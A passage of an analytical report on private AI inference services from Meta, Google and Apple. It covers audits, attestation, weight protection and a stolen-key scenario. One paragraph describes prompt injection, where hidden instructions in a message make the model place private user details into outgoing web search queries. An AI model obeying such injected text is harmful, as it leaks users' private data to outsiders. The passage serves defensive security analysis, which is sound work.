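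Private Processing also lets some data leave the virtual machine by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query, and the virtual machine sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. The model can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn the feature off.

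An attacker could use this exit through prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a message take control of the model. The instructions could tell the model to put private details into a search query. This weakens Meta's argument, in its list of threats, that prompt injection cannot expose data to outsiders because the features share no data with anyone. Meta limits the number of queries partly for this reason, which reduces how much data can leak but does not prevent leaks.

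### Return of the answer

The virtual machine encrypts the answer with a key that it shares only with the user's device, so nobody in between can read the answer or change it unnoticed, but its size is still visible. The auditors rated this leak a low risk, and Meta chose not to fix it, arguing that an attacker would learn very little about users it could not identify. Anonymous routing makes the leak less harmful, but if the routing failed, the operator would learn something about a known person from the length of each answer.

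### How thorough were the audits?

The Trail of Bits audit is the most informative of the published reviews. Six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on Private Processing in February 2025, while Meta was still developing it. They reported 28 issues. By August 2025, Meta had dealt with them as follows:

| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
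| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Meta only partly resolved two serious issues. Outsiders cannot rebuild its software, and attestation does not fully prove that a machine belongs to Meta. The auditors did not test physical attacks or examine the firmware from AMD and Nvidia.

NCC Group (2025), another security firm, reviewed much of the same system and reported 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Of the 28 Trail of Bits findings, 12 were only informational, and the two reviews may overlap, so *Writing Help* overstates the danger by describing all 49 findings as vulnerabilities.

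NCC Group (2025) also spent at least 85 working days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute. The review covered the architecture, the encryption and attestation between servers, a relay that hides IP addresses, and a log system. Google's main layers therefore resemble Meta's.

Apple commissions quarterly audits of how it sets up, checks and protects its PCC machines, but states that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services. The report for the year to April 2026 predates the move to Google Cloud, where Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. The audits are therefore evidence of careful procedures, but not that the answers are correct or that the new deployment is secure.

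### Whose interests do the services protect?

All three services mainly promise users privacy. Meta runs its own models on its own servers, so it has little need to hide the weights from the host. Apple's models run on Google's machines, where the enclaves should also make it harder for Google's staff to copy the models. But in its announcement Apple promises only to protect user data, and Google helped build the models.

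Users get less help proving that an answer is correct. WhatsApp users can export a record of a request, the response and the machine's attestation report. The report covers the machine's software and public key but not the response, so the record does not prove to anyone else that the machine produced the response.

OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a service that comes closer to combining these protections. Its enclave signs hashes of each request and its answer, along with the time, using a key that attestation ties to the enclave. However, the enclave is only a gateway that forwards requests to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run the models. The signature proves that an answer passed through the gateway, but a company could still substitute a cheaper model. The company also receives the request, though from an address that doesn't identify the user.

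### A secret model on a customer's server

When a company installs its proprietary model on a customer's hardware, the customer becomes the host, and the company releases the key to the weights only after attestation succeeds. Several of the layers then serve a different purpose.

Anonymous routing would be counterproductive, because the owner needs to know which machine is requesting the key. The owner can list the approved processors in advance and refuse all others. Limits on staff access must now keep the customer's administrators out of a virtual machine on the customer's own computer. The customer also needs to know that the owner's software will not send the customer's prompts elsewhere. The customer can inspect the software before installing it, or block the server's internet access once the key has arrived.

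The owner can refuse to release the key the next time the machine starts, for example if a licence has expired or someone has found a flaw in the firmware. But the customer may have extracted the weights by then, since it can work on the hardware for as long as it likes. Hess and colleagues cite cheap, repeatable attacks that extract attestation keys from two older generations of AMD server processors by disturbing the chip's voltage.

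The auditors advised Meta to lock its servers in sealed enclosures and install switches that cut the power if anyone opens an enclosure. These measures are much less convincing on a customer's premises, because the customer they are supposed to stop controls the building. A model owner who wants comparable protection has to keep the hardware in a data centre that the customer cannot enter.

### What happens if someone steals an attestation key?

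Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key from one AMD processor and sets up a fake Private Processing server. The fake is an ordinary computer, so the attacker can read everything it receives. The layers would have the following effects.

1. Attestation and encryption do not help. The attacker signs a report that contains the phone's nonce and the fake server's public key, and the phone then encrypts its messages for the fake server.
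2. The log of approved software does not help either, because the attacker can copy the hashes and Cloudflare's signatures from a genuine machine.
3. Meta also logs the certificates of its processors. If phones check this log, they should reject a key from a chip that Meta never registered. This does not stop an insider who took the key from one of Meta's own machines. It may also miss a chip that someone tampered with before it arrived, since Meta trusts the identity that a machine presents when it first joins.
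4. Routing blocks most outsiders. Phones encrypt the outer layer of each connection request for Meta's gateway, so an outsider would also need the gateway's private key. An insider who controls the choice of machine could send traffic to the fake server but could not pick out a particular user.
5. Limits on storage protect past sessions, because the genuine machines kept no copies. But phones resend the conversation so far with every new request, so the attacker also receives the earlier messages of any conversation that continues.

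The attacker most likely to succeed is therefore an insider, who would collect messages from more or less random users. Many of those messages would contain names, so the users might not stay anonymous. The insider could also falsify the summaries, and the phone would give no warning.

To stop the attack, Meta has to notice the theft and revoke the processor's certificate. Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, but each signed list is valid for 24 hours, so the attacker could keep presenting an old list for up to a day. Updating the firmware gives a processor a new attestation key, but the voltage attack on one of the older AMD generations also reveals future keys, so Meta would have to retire such a chip.

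The damage also depends on how many machines share a key. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative key that works across many processors. Hess and colleagues advised Meta against using this shared key because an insider could steal it from a single machine that never appears in the log. Meta uses a separate key for each chip.

On Google Cloud, Apple's requirement of attestation from two independent vendors should stop an attacker who has stolen only an Intel key, at least for the components it covers. The attacker would also need to defeat the other vendor's attestation.

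A model owner has fewer ways to limit the damage. Revoking the certificate a day later would protect WhatsApp users' future messages, but it would not recover a stolen model. A list of approved processors would stop a thief who has a key from an unapproved machine, but not a customer who extracts the key from an approved one.
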